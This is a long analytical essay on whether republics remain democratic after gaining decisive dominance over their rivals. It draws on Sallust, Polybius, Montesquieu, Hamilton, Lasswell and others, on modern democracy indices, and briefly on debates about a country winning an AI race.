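# Whether republics stay democratic after gaining decisive dominance over rivals

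## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

Occasionally a self-governing state grows so strong that no rival, or likely alliance of rivals, could defeat it. Political thinkers have long asked whether its citizens then go on choosing and removing their rulers, or whether power passes to one person or a small group. The Roman historian Sallust blamed the ruin of his own republic on the loss of a feared enemy. Other writers hold that safety from attack lets free institutions survive, because wars enlarge armies and increase the powers of whoever commands them. Still others think the balance of power abroad matters less than whether rulers depend on their own people for taxes, work and soldiers.

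Most of the argument concerns three states: Rome, Athens and the United States. Rome defeated Carthage, its main rival in the western Mediterranean, in 202 BC, overthrew the kingdom of Macedon in 168 and razed Carthage in 146. A group of senators and their followers killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133, Sulla marched a Roman army on the city in 88, and Julius Caesar started a civil war in 49. In 27 BC the Senate gave Caesar's heir the name Augustus, which is usually taken as the start of rule by emperors. Athens took command of a Greek alliance against Persia in 478 BC and turned it into an empire, which it lost in 404 when Sparta defeated it after a long war. Oligarchs overthrew the Athenian democracy in 411 and again in 404, but democrats regained power within about a year each time. Macedon defeated Athens and its allies at Chaeronea in 338 and excluded the poorer citizens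 from politics in 322. The United States came out of the Second World War in 1945 as the strongest state in the world, and from 1949 it faced a Soviet Union with atomic bombs. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, describes it as the only superpower after the Soviet collapse of 1991. The United States has held its national elections on schedule since 1945.

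### Republics, democracies and checks

A republic is a state in which law, not a ruler, decides who holds office, for how long and with what powers. This definition leaves open how many people have a say. James Madison used a narrower one in *Federalist, no. 39*, a January 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He held that a true republic draws all its powers directly or indirectly from "the great body of the people", and that its officials serve for a limited time, at pleasure or during good behaviour. He complained that writers had applied the word to Holland, where the people were the source of no authority, and to Venice, where a small body of hereditary nobles held absolute power. The wider definition suits a historical test better because it includes Rome and Venice. Madison's is attractive, but scholars dispute how democratic Rome ever was, and a strict reading of him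 might exclude it before the inquiry began.

A democracy is a state whose ordinary citizens can choose and remove those who govern. According to National Affairs' *What Is a Republic?*, Madison kept the word for direct rule by the assembled people, which confined it to small territories. Today it covers elected governments as well. It is harder to settle who counts as a citizen. Athens excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. According to the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), most analysts date the start of real democracy in the United States to 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act. Taken strictly, that would mean the country became the world's strongest state twenty years before it became a democracy. It is therefore more useful to compare how much say a state's recognised citizens had before and after dominance, and to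 record separately whether the circle of citizens grew or shrank.

Internal checks are the courts, assemblies, elections, rival offices, free press and law-bound army that can each stop or remove a ruler. The other checks can fail while elections continue, so V-Dem's distinction between two kinds of democracy is useful. Its "electoral democracy" requires free and recurring elections, universal suffrage, freedom to form parties and a reasonably level field in speech and media. "Liberal democracy" adds working restraints on the executive by the legislature and the courts, and equal civil liberties under the rule of law. On the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines both sets of criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, Nord and colleagues put the United States at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 the score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 and the score for judicial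 constraints from 0.90 to 0.84. The electoral components held steady, partly because V-Dem rescores the quality of elections only in years that have one. Whether a state "stayed democratic" may therefore depend on whether the term covers only its elections or also the restraints on whoever wins them.

### What counts as decisive dominance

A state has decisive dominance when no rival or likely coalition could defeat it or endanger its survival. People often confuse this dominance with three lesser things.

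Decisive dominance requires more than winning a war or building an empire. *Hêgemonía*, an article on the Greek idea of leadership, describes how Sparta broke the power of Athens in 404 BC and recovered its old leadership of Greece, but was crushed by Thebes at Leuctra a generation later, in 371. Athens, as the anthropologist Barfield recounts, had built the first maritime empire out of an alliance against Persia and become the largest and richest city-state in its region, yet Sparta remained strong enough throughout those years to beat it, and eventually did.

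Finally, a great power, even the greatest, does not have decisive dominance while a rival still stands. The United States had an atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, an article on the world after the Cold War, still counts power as balanced in those years because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. He treats Napoleon's France the same way, because it was a potential master of the continent but no match for the British navy.

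Monteiro calls the United States' position after the Cold War unipolarity, meaning a system with a single great power. He distinguishes it from empire, because other states remain legally equal and independent, and from hegemony, which he defines as control over how every other state behaves abroad. In practice, a state can be far stronger than another without controlling it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger side by every measure but failed to get the government it wanted.

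Nuclear weapons make it hard to say whether the United States counts as decisively dominant. Monteiro considers it the only great power, but it coexists with eight other nuclear states, including Russia, China and North Korea, each with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. Russia could also do the United States more damage than any enemy could have done to Rome after 146 BC. The United States has therefore never been decisively dominant if "endanger its survival" is read strictly, though it qualified from 1991 if the test is whether any rival could conquer it or match its reach. The American case is weaker evidence under the strict reading.

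In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". This is a stronger condition than decisive dominance, because a state that nobody can beat may still be unable to subdue everybody else. People who discuss AI ask the historical question because some of them want a democracy, usually the United States, to build the most powerful systems first and so gain such an advantage. If supremacy tends to undo self-government at home, winning that race could erode the democracy its supporters hope to protect. Mateusz lists this danger alongside war and loss of control over the AI itself.

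### How self-government ends

Because a dominant state is by definition safe from conquest, it can lose self-government only from within. Most democracies end that way anyway. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) classified 195 cases in which a country dropped out of the democratic or "free" category. Invasion explains no more than a tenth of the losses in any of the three datasets he compares. Most of the rest were caused by military coups or by sitting leaders, in proportions that depend on the period. In the Polity data, which reach back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44 percent of the losses and incumbents for 49 percent. In the ratings of the monitoring group Freedom House, which start in 1972, the figures are 23 and 76 percent. Treisman attributes the shift to a steep fall in coups, with no unusual rise in subversion by insiders.

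A coup or a civil war ends self-government by force. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines coups as "illegal attempts by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive". She adds the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Some cases are harder to classify because both the leader and the army act. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament, abrogated the constitution and suspended supreme court justices, and then the army removed him. Treisman codes the case as a transformation by the incumbent because the president acted first.

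Executive aggrandizement is slower and mostly legal. In Bermeo's account, elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one", putting each change to a vote or decreeing it after winning a free election, so that they can claim a mandate for it. Turkey is her fullest example, and no single event there looks like the end of a democracy. A 2010 referendum approved constitutional changes that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

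A narrow elite can also capture the state without abolishing its institutions. Elections continue and offices change hands, but only among people the inner group accepts. Introducing a journal issue on backsliding, the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS, 2024) describes three routes that strengthen the executive and a fourth, elite collusion, that erodes democracy but need not concentrate power in the executive. Madison's Venice is an example of the result. This kind of loss barely shows up in counts like Treisman's, which classify breakdowns by whether an army, an invader or an incumbent caused them. A historian looking for it has to ask a vaguer question, such as whether ordinary citizens could still have removed the people at the top against the wishes of the rest of the elite.

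How a republic stops being democratic matters because a theory about dominance usually predicts one kind of failure. A president packing the courts, for example, is not evidence that supremacy leads generals to fight each other for control of the state.

### What would show that dominance was the cause

Showing that dominance caused a republic to lose its freedom requires evidence that the dominance came before the decline began, that some mechanism connects the two, and that similar states that never became dominant fared better.

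Dominance rarely arrives on one day, which makes the order of events hard to establish. Rome's might date from 202, 168 or 146 BC, and a historian who can choose among these dates can place the same quarrel in the Senate before or after dominance. A test therefore needs a starting date chosen from the military facts alone, before anyone looks at the domestic record.

A mechanism is a chain of steps, each of which leaves traces, such as who commanded the armies, who paid them, what candidates promised, and which court lost a power and when. One classic theory says that supremacy removes a useful fear, and the other says that it removes a harmful one. Both assume that a dominant state feels safe, which may be wrong. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after 1989, a period that made up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter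 of its total time at war. Those enemies could not have conquered it, but a government can use even a weak enemy to frighten voters or expand its own powers. Anyone who uses either theory to explain an outcome must therefore show that the fear went away.

Most arguments from history are weakest in the comparison they make. Treisman finds that democracies are more likely to survive when they are economically developed and have long experience of democracy. A state that has outgrown all its rivals will often be rich and well established, so it would look sturdier than an average country for reasons unrelated to its dominance. It is just as easy to blame dominance for decline that has other causes. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* names four known threats to democracy: polarization, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and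 executive aggrandizement. All four also occur in countries that are not dominant. V-Dem listed 44 countries as moving toward autocracy in 2025, including Italy, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, and at most one of the 44 was dominant in any sense. Democratic decline in a dominant republic is therefore weak evidence that dominance harms democracy, unless the decline goes further or faster than it does elsewhere.

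One remedy is to match cases. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an incumbent's attack with similar ones that did not. The leaders in both groups attacked the media, civil society and the judges with much the same tactics, and where democracy survived, it was often because the incumbent had blundered badly enough to lose office. This is a problem for structural theories, because it suggests that outcomes depend heavily on luck, and there are too few dominant republics for the luck to average out. The other remedy is to compare the same state at different times. Athens is useful for this because it had an empire and then lost it, under largely the same constitution.

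### How long to wait

The verdict also depends on how long the observer watches. If a republic has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it will have failed within 20 years is about 18 percent, and most observers would call it stable. Within 120 years the chance is about 70 percent, even though the yearly risk has not changed.

In practice, the risk of democratic breakdown changes over time. Good Authority, a political science website, published model estimates for the United States that put the yearly risk at almost 1 in 25 at its nineteenth-century peak and at less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. If the risk stayed at its peak, more than half of such democracies would break down within 20 years, while at the 2016 level fewer than one in 25 would break down within 120 years. The 2016 estimate predates the fall in V-Dem's score and covers only outright breakdown, which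 a state can avoid even if it loses many of its checks on power.

Whether a republic appears to stay democratic can depend on how long after its victory the test ends. Twenty years after the destruction of Carthage, Rome was a republic under strain that still elected its magistrates every year, but after 120 years it was ruled by Augustus. The American scores also fell, over a shorter period. V-Dem's index for the United States was 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term, a quarter of a century after the Soviet collapse, and 0.57 nine years later. Ending a test too early can also make a temporary decline look permanent. An observer in 404 BC would have concluded that Athenian democracy was finished, but it returned the next year and lasted another eighty. V-Dem currently counts ten countries, including Poland and Brazil, as recovering from a period of decline.

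Longer tests have problems too, because over a century almost any state will go through wars, economic upheavals and changes in who counts as a citizen, any of which might explain the outcome better than a victory that nobody alive remembers. The length of the test should probably depend on how supremacy is supposed to affect the republic. Twenty years is enough if it changes what voters demand at the next few elections, but the test needs to cover several generations if it slowly turns citizen soldiers into the followers of particular generals. A republic that has survived so far counts as an unfinished observation, not a success. Monteiro, writing some twenty years after the Soviet collapse, thought the era of American dominance was too short to test theories of this kind. That era has now lasted 35 years, if the American lead has held that long. Rome was still electing two consuls a year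 in 111 BC, 35 years after the fall of Carthage and more than a decade before Caesar was born.

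## The view that supremacy erodes republics

In 111 BC Rome was also starting a war against Jugurtha, who had seized the North African kingdom of Numidia and bribed Roman senators to let him keep it. About seventy years later, Sallust used the story in *The War with Jugurtha* to explain what had gone wrong at Rome since the destruction of Carthage. He had seen much of it himself. In *Metus Hostilis*, an essay on Sallust and American strategy, Rehman (2021) notes that Sallust commanded a legion for Caesar in the civil wars, governed North Africa, was accused of extortion there, and left politics after Caesar's murder. Earlier Greek writers had observed that an outside threat holds a people together, and Sallust used this idea to explain how a republic dies.

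### Sallust on the loss of a feared enemy

Sallust writes that before 146 BC the Senate and people governed together with moderation, and citizens did not fight one another for glory or power. He attributes this to Rome's rivals, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state." In his account, the fall of Carthage removed that fear, prosperity encouraged arrogance and self-indulgence, and Romans of every rank began to take what they could.

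In Sallust's account, both sides behaved badly, but the nobles came out ahead because they could act together, while the commons were numerous and scattered. A few men controlled the treasury, the provinces, the public offices and the triumphs (Rome's victory parades), while ordinary citizens bore poverty and military service. Generals shared the plunder with a few friends, and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' parents and small children off their land. Open conflict began only when some nobles turned against this arrangement. Sallust had in mind Tiberius Gracchus and his brother Gaius, a later tribune.

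In *Catiline's War*, an earlier book about a failed conspiracy of 63 BC, Sallust gives more weight to money and character. People who had easily borne hardship found leisure and wealth a curse. They grew greedy for power and riches, learned to think one thing and say another, and chose friends for what they could get from them. The change was slow, and for a while Romans sometimes punished offenders, but in the end a just government became "cruel and intolerable".

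Neither of Sallust's books tries to separate two possible causes of Rome's corruption. Rome lost its great enemy and acquired the plunder of Carthage and Corinth in the same year. A sceptic could explain the corruption by the plunder alone, without any appeal to fear. Separating the two causes would require a state that lost its enemy without getting rich, or one that got rich while its enemy was still a threat.

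Sallust was also inconsistent about when the trouble started. *‘Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean’* (Paleo‐Paz, 2023) shows that he moved the date back with each work. In *Catiline's War*, the fear of Carthage disappears in 146 BC, but serious decline begins only with Sulla's return from the East more than sixty years later. In *The War with Jugurtha*, discord begins as soon as the fear goes. In the *Histories*, his last work, which survives only in fragments, the cause is human nature, always struggling for liberty, glory or domination. People turn that struggle outward for as long as they fear an enemy. Paleo‐Paz finds three outbreaks of internal conflict in Sallust's writings: the expulsion of the kings, the quarrel between the patrician nobility and the plebeians once fear of the Etruscans had faded, and the conflicts after the fall of Carthage.

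Some scholars think Sallust grew gloomier as he aged. *Cycles of History*, a conference paper, argues instead that he always thought Romans were prone to faction and capable of concord only under threat. On this reading, the virtuous early Romans of *Catiline's War* are a literary device. Sallust wanted a clean break in 146 BC so that Catiline, the chief conspirator, would look like the product of a uniquely rotten age.

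The cyclical reading makes the theory more useful because historians can check a pattern that repeats, but it also raises a difficult case. When fear of the Etruscans faded, the plebeians withdrew from the city in protest and won their own tribunes and, eventually, access to the consulship. So on Sallust's own account, an earlier loss of fear left ordinary citizens with more power. Discord alone does not explain the loss of self-government. Sallust also needs his claim that after 146 the nobles were rich and united enough to win.

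If fear of rivals were the only thing keeping the peace within republics, every republic would be likely to decay after defeating its last rival. In *Channeling Conflict through Antagonistic Rhetoric in the War with Catiline*, Kapust (2011) accepts that Sallust seems to make Rome's decline inevitable, but thinks Sallust's position was more complicated because he also gave antagonism a healthy role.

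### Polybius's two forecasts

Paleo‐Paz reads Sallust as saying that no law or institution could secure concord. A century earlier, the Greek historian Polybius had thought that Rome's institutions could secure it, at least for a time. Polybius came to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC, befriended the Scipio who later destroyed Carthage, and stood beside him as it burned.

Polybius, in *The Histories*, describes a mixed constitution in which consuls, Senate and people could each obstruct the others. A consul in the field depended on the Senate, despite his seemingly total power, because it controlled his army's grain, clothing and pay and decided whether to replace him when his year was up. The people ratified or rejected his treaties and called him to account when he left office. A single tribune could stop the Senate from meeting. The Senate could ease or tighten the public contracts from which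 a great many citizens made money, and its members judged most of the important civil suits.

In book 6, chapter 18, Polybius explains how this arrangement copes with success. Danger from abroad makes the three parts cooperate. Once it has passed, idleness and flattery often make people insolent, and one part may try to dominate. The other two can then block it, and because each part knows this, the balance between them stays roughly the same. Their fear of one another restrains them, as fear of Carthage restrains the Romans in Sallust's account.

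In chapter 57 of the same book, Polybius is much more pessimistic about a state that has survived great dangers and reached "supremacy and uncontested sovereignty". Long prosperity makes private life extravagant and competition for office fiercer than it should be. The people come to resent the greed of some leaders, while other leaders flatter them to win votes. Eventually the people refuse to obey the ruling class or even to be its equals, and demand the largest share of everything. The result is mob rule, though the state calls itself free and democratic.

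Polybius and Sallust agree that supremacy corrupts, but Sallust says a few nobles capture the state, while Polybius says the crowd does. Neither outcome is rule by an emperor, but in Polybius's general cycle of constitutions, mob rule eventually gives way to a single ruler.

His two chapters are harder to reconcile. Lane's *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* (2026) treats them as parts of one theory, in which the mixed constitution halts the natural cycle of decay only for a time, and the prosperity it creates finally undoes it. The wording supports this reading, since chapter 18 deals with relief after a particular danger and chapter 57 with "long established prosperity". The checks also work only while somebody wants to use them. The people and consuls can use them to stop an overreaching Senate, but the checks help less once voters and candidates across the system begin to want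 the wrong things.

According to *Polybius on the Roman Constitution*, Cuntz proposed in 1902 that Polybius added the few passages foretelling decline when he revised the book after the events of 133 BC, the year Tiberius Gracchus died. Later scholars divided the text into many more layers, often on poor grounds. But if Cuntz was right about chapter 57, Polybius wrote it in response to trouble that had already begun, and it loses most of its value as a prediction.

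Polybius thought some states could not survive even briefly without an outside threat. He compared Athens to a ship whose sailors obey the captain in a storm, then quarrel about the course once the sea is smooth, and wreck the ship within sight of the harbour. In his view, Athens had no mixed constitution and so nothing to hold its citizens together once danger had passed.

### The story of Scipio Nasica

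Publius Scipio Nasica is supposed to have foreseen all this in the years before the last war with Carthage. When the elder Cato urged the Senate to destroy the city, holding up a fresh fig to show how close it lay by sea, Nasica opposed him. In Plutarch's version, which Rehman quotes, Nasica wanted the fear of Carthage to remain as a bridle on the multitude, since the city was too weak to conquer Rome and too strong for Romans to despise. Augustine later praised him for understanding that security is dangerous to weak characters.

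If Nasica really argued this, the theory passed a hard test, because he made the prediction before the event. But Rehman thinks that later writers "probably retroactively" gave him the reasoning. Plutarch wrote about 250 years after Nasica, and even he says only that this was probably the motive. Nasica could have had other reasons to oppose the war, and after the Republic collapsed, writers would have been tempted to credit him with foresight.

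Even if the story is true, it is hard to reconcile with Sallust's claim that harmony lasted until 146 BC. Plutarch's Nasica was worried because prosperity had already made the people insolent, and they were already defying the Senate, while Carthage still stood.

### Montesquieu and the distant army

The French political philosopher Montesquieu rejected the idea that Rome had ever been harmonious. In his *Considerations* on the greatness and decline of the Romans (1734), he argued that Rome had always had internal quarrels and needed them. He thought men so fierce in war would not be submissive at home, and that a republic in which everybody is quiet has probably lost its liberty. For him, the question was why quarrels that had once ended in compromise began to end in civil war.

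His answer in chapter 9 depends on distance. While Rome ruled only Italy, each consul raised his own army, so different citizens served under his successor. Recruits had to own enough property to have a stake in the city, and the Senate was near enough to watch the generals. Once the legions crossed the Alps and the sea, soldiers stayed in conquered countries for several campaigns at a time and slowly stopped thinking of themselves as citizens. Generals who controlled whole kingdoms realized how strong they were. The men came to rely entirely on their commander instead of Rome, until Romans could no longer tell whether the man leading an army in a province was their general or their enemy.

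Polybius admired the Senate's power to restrain a consul by controlling his army's supplies. A rich province would undo that check, because a general who can feed and reward his troops from it no longer depends on the Senate's vote. This can happen without anyone becoming greedier or lazier.

Montesquieu gave a second cause, the growth of the city. After the Italian allies revolted, Rome extended citizenship to them, and ambitious men brought in whole towns to swing or disrupt the votes. The assemblies became so chaotic that people could not be sure whether a law had passed. He concluded that the laws that had helped a small republic grow were poorly suited to governing it once it was large.

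His argument concerns expansion more than supremacy, since long overseas campaigns against a dangerous rival would separate soldiers from citizens just as well, perhaps faster. His argument also leaves more room for remedies than Sallust's does. A government can rotate its commanders and pay its veterans itself, but it can hardly recreate the fear of an enemy once its rivals are defeated.

### The American versions

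Americans took up the argument long before their country was dominant. Rehman recounts that in 1781 John Adams told his teenage son John Quincy that almost every syllable of Sallust deserved study. By 1821 John Quincy was secretary of state, and many Americans wanted to help the Greeks win independence from Turkey. In his *Speech to the U.S. House of Representatives* on 4 July that year, he argued that the United States should wish freedom well everywhere but defend only its own. If it joined foreign causes, even the cause of independence, it would be drawn into other nations' wars of greed and ambition, and its policy would shift imperceptibly "from liberty to force". The country might come to dictate to the world, he warned, but it would no longer govern itself in spirit.

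This is thin as a theory because Adams described a change of character rather than the failure of any particular institution. He also did not oppose expansion, and had supported it in Spanish Florida.

The United States beat Spain within months in 1898 and took Puerto Rico and the Philippines, where the Filipinos revolted in February 1899. That year, the platform of the American Anti-Imperialist League, whose members included Andrew Carnegie and William James, described how a colonial war could damage elections at home. An administration could ignore the issues on which it had won office, start a war, fill the civil service with its supporters, censor the news and then demand everyone's backing for as long as it chose to fight. The League cared about the Filipinos, but it resented the betrayal of American institutions more.

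Sumner, a political economist, made the economic case in *The Conquest of the United States by Spain*, a lecture at Yale in January 1899. He expected the great social conflict of the coming century to be between democracy and plutocracy, or rule by the rich, and he thought empire would help the rich. It would create corrupt contracts at home and in the colonies, distract the public from what the wealthy were doing, move public money into the hands of a few schemers, and require debt and taxes, which weigh most heavily on the poor. He cited Spain as a warning because it had as much self-government as any country in Europe in the early 1500s and gave it up for imperial glory.

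He also noticed that the argument for ruling Filipinos without their consent could be used equally well against Black voters in the United States. Expansionists were arguing that some peoples were unfit to govern themselves, and a Southern senator had just thanked one of them for proving that the South had been right for thirty years.

Sumner argued that ruling other people harms a republic and that being secure from them helps it. He told his audience that it is easy to have liberty "when you have no dangerous neighbors", and he blamed the weakness of parliamentary government in Germany on the emperor's importance to national defence. Sallust would have disagreed that security helps a republic.

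Sumner doubted that the United States, once it governed the Philippines, would ever give them up except to superior force, but it recognised their independence in 1946. This counts against his belief that a republic which acquires colonies must turn into an empire of the old kind, though it leaves open whether the contracts and debts had the effects he feared.

Chalmers Johnson, a specialist in East Asian politics and a former CIA consultant, revived the argument during the Iraq war. In *Empire v. Democracy* (2007), he counted 737 American military bases overseas, using the Pentagon's inventory for 2005, and treated them as a new form of empire. He argued that maintaining this empire requires large standing forces, an arms industry on which the economy comes to depend, almost continuous war and extensive secrecy, all of which strengthen the president. Johnson thought Congress and the courts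 had grown too servile to resist. He feared a military dictatorship or, more probably, a civilian equivalent behind a constitutional façade.

He concludes that a country can be a democracy or an empire but "cannot be both". He contrasts Rome, which kept its empire and lost its republic, with Britain, which gave up its empire after the Second World War and remained a democracy. To explain Britain's choice, he quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that officials knew massacres could keep India under control but that the British public would not tolerate them.

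Part of this is the moral claim that governing people without their consent is tyranny, so a democracy that does it contradicts its own principles. But governments can sustain such a contradiction for a long time. Britain had given the vote to all adults on equal terms by 1928 and did not leave India until 1947, so for nearly twenty years it was a full democracy at home while ruling India without its people's consent. Johnson opens with the milder claim that combining democracy and empire is unstable. This is easier to defend, but he gives no date by which the combination should have broken down.

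Johnson also disagrees with Sallust about fear, arguing that supremacy keeps producing new enemies. Secret operations abroad, he says, provoke retaliation, which he calls "blowback", and a public that never heard of the operations then supports revenge.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence against each

This tradition contains four separate mechanisms. Citizens lose the unity that fear of a rival gave them, the spoils of victory enrich a few, armies become loyal to their commanders, and officials bring home the methods they used to rule other people. Only the loss of unity follows from dominance itself. The other three require conquest, or at least long wars and occupations. A state can undertake these while it still has a strong rival, and a dominant state can choose not to.

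If lost unity is the cause, discord should rise after fear of the enemy fades and subside when a serious new enemy appears. Equally bitter conflict while Carthage was still dangerous would count against Sallust, and so would decades of concord after its destruction. Discord that followed the predicted pattern would not be enough to support his view, because the early plebeians gained from discord. The evidence must also show that citizens lost the power to remove their rulers because they were divided. Rehman's argument that competition with China could discipline American politics relies on the second part of the prediction, that unity returns with a new rival.

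On this view, the spoils of conquest should let a narrow elite capture the government, a claim that financial records can help test. The explanation fails if ordinary citizens received most of the gains, or if the men who bought elections and built factions used wealth unrelated to conquest. Similar bribery and inequality in states that had conquered nobody would also suggest another cause. In a modern country, the money would mostly pass through the public budget, as Sumner expected, so the test is whether military spending and debt moved wealth and influence toward the rich, whereas a war paid for by heavy taxes on the rich would move them away.

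Montesquieu's mechanism ends in a coup or a civil war. He would be wrong if armies that had spent years abroad regularly refused to march on the capital, or if the generals who seized power had mostly commanded troops stationed near home. Johnson himself doubts that the mechanism applies to the United States. He argues that courts taught the ranks that obeying an illegal order is risky when they punished low-ranking soldiers for abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq while their superiors went free. He adds that senior officers have little reason to overthrow a system that already gives them money, prestige and good jobs.

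If colonial methods returned home, the result would look more like executive aggrandizement, with officials using censorship, surveillance or emergency powers on citizens after first using them on foreigners. A technique that the police used at home before the army used it abroad did not come from the empire, and one that is just as common in countries without dependencies probably did not either. Public opinion at home can also restrain officials abroad, as in Arendt's account of British rule in India. Johnson admits that British opinion did not always do so, and gives the savage war in Kenya in the 1950s as an example. But if voters at home usually forced their government to rule more gently abroad, a country would not have to choose between empire and democracy in the way he thought.

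## The view that supremacy protects republics

On this view, danger from abroad concentrates power in the hands of whoever commands the defence, so a state that no rival can threaten should be able to spread that power out again. Americans had been making this argument for more than a century when Sumner told his Yale audience in 1899 that liberty is easy without dangerous neighbours. If the argument is right, Sallust was wrong to think that fear of a rival protects a republic.

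### Hamilton on armies and islands

In *The Federalist 8*, Alexander Hamilton (1787) urged New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution by asking them to imagine the American states as separate countries. He argued that neighbouring countries fight, so each state would fear the others. The weaker states would be the first to build forts and raise permanent professional armies, to make up for having fewer people and less money. They would also have to strengthen their executives, because war by its nature increases executive power "at the expence of the legislative authority." Small states with disciplined armies had often beaten larger states without them, so the larger states would soon copy the weaker ones. Before long, every part of the country would have the same "engines of despotism" as Europe.

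Federalist No. 8 argues that people who live in constant alarm eventually "become willing to run the risk of being less free". They don't want a despot, but each concession looks reasonable when they make it. Rivalry keeps the process going because no state can safely disarm while its neighbours are arming. A state without rivals escapes that pressure, which is the best reason to think supremacy might protect republics.

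Hamilton then compared countries that are rarely invaded with countries in constant danger of invasion. In the first, the army is small and weaker than the citizens, who neither love nor fear the soldiers but tolerate them as a necessary evil. Such an army can put down a mob or a small faction but not the united body of the people. In the second, the army must be large and always ready, which raises the importance of soldiers relative to citizens. People in the war zones get used to having their rights infringed, and come to see the soldiers first as protectors, then as superiors and finally as masters.

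Hamilton's example of the first kind was Britain. The sea and a powerful navy protected it, so it needed only enough troops at home to hold off a sudden landing until the militia could gather. Hamilton thought this had preserved British liberty despite widespread corruption, and that if Britain had been on the Continent, it would probably have come under one man's absolute power. He thought a united America could enjoy a similar advantage "for ages", because Europe was far away and its colonies near America were weak.

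Britain in 1787 was safe from invasion but hardly supreme, having just lost the American war to its own colonists and France. Hamilton's argument is therefore about safety, which a country can have without dominating others. He also claimed only that an army as small as Britain's would not take away the people's freedom, and he allowed that they might lose it in some other way.

Hamilton argued that the constant wars of ancient Greece had not produced standing armies because the Greeks were nations of soldiers, whereas modern people are busy making money and modern governments can raise enough revenue to pay professionals. Like Montesquieu, he feared an army separate from the citizens, but Montesquieu thought distant conquests created one, while Hamilton thought nearby enemies did. A dominant state has no dangerous enemies nearby, which removes the cause Hamilton identified, but it may still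 have many soldiers far away, as Montesquieu feared.

### Hintze and the garrison state

The German historian Otto Hintze gave the argument a more general form in a 1906 lecture in Dresden, translated as *Military organization and the organization of the state*. He held that pressure from neighbours shapes a constitution, as class conflict does. The Continental powers needed large armies and developed absolute monarchies, while England could manage without a large army and kept its parliament.

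Poland complicates this pattern. It had exposed borders and a parliament strong enough to stop its kings from building a large army, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided all its territory. If threatened states that refuse to centralise tend to disappear, looking only at the states that survived will make the link between danger and despotism seem stronger than it is. Poland's fate also shows why citizens might knowingly accept Hamilton's bargain.

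In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) considered how modern weapons would affect the bargain. He described a possible society in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers, replace businessmen as the most powerful group. He thought this future was probable but not inevitable, and described it to help social scientists decide what to study first. Great powers had given their armies enormous authority in emergencies, but no modern industrial state had yet made the arrangement permanent.

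Lasswell argues that once aircraft can kill civilians far behind the front, the whole population shares the danger, which he calls the "socialization of danger". In his account, the country then becomes a single enterprise for fighting, and because a few resentful workers can stop an assembly line, its rulers must think constantly about morale. Officers learn propaganda, personnel management and public relations. They reduce income differences somewhat and eliminate unemployment, largely by redefining it, but everyone must work on pain of death.

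In the state Lasswell describes, political institutions lose their functions, though some keep their names. Plebiscites, which allow only unanimous displays of feeling, replace elections. The rulers suppress rival parties and choose their own successors. If any large assembly survives, it meets briefly each year to approve decisions the leaders have already made. Lasswell expected such a state to keep calling itself democratic, and he distinguished this "mystic" democracy from real democracy, in which many people share authority and control.

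A republic that dominates its rivals may still face the danger that, in Lasswell's account, leads to a garrison state. His mechanism depends on whether citizens feel exposed to attack at home, and they can feel exposed even when their country could not lose a war. Americans have been exposed in this sense since the Soviet Union acquired missiles that could reach their cities, even in years when no rival could have conquered them. But the United States held competitive elections throughout the Cold War, so shared danger does not produce a garrison state by itself.

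### A weaker state is not always a freer one

If danger builds up the state, the state should weaken when the danger fades. Desch (1996), in *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, applied this reasoning to the years after the Soviet collapse. The world wars and the Cold War had widened the range of things states did and made states more cohesive. Desch thought the end of the Cold War might be a "threat trough", a period of much less military competition. He predicted that some states would break up and that many would stop growing and perhaps shrink a little, though the state as an institution would survive.

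This helps Hamilton's case less than it first appears to. A smaller state has fewer means of oppressing people, but whether anybody can stop it from using them depends on internal checks, not on its scope or cohesion. A government may be unable to collect taxes in the provinces and still jail its opponents in the capital. When Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, the Roman state was too weak to control one of its own generals, and that weakness did not protect the citizens' liberty.

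Half of Desch's forecast, a loss of cohesion after the enemy has gone, is very close to the discord Sallust described at Rome. So if Desch is right, both older theories predict part of what happens in a threat trough, and much depends on whether a republic cuts its army and emergency powers before its factions fall out. Making the cuts first removes the tools the factions would have fought over, but once the factions have fallen out, they may not trust each other enough to give those tools up.

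### Gibler's three steps

The political scientist Douglas Gibler supplied the best evidence that danger concentrates power. In *The Territorial Peace* (2012), he argues that threats to a country's home territory, specifically, do this in three steps.

First, the public demands protection. An attack on the homeland threatens people's lives and land, so they set other issues aside and turn to their leader. They also become less tolerant of anyone outside the majority. Gibler tests this on survey answers from 36 countries. Democracies usually have more tolerant citizens. But in posts about the book for the Monkey Cage, a political science blog, he reports that democracy was no longer significantly related to tolerance once he accounted for whether another state was disputing the country's territory.

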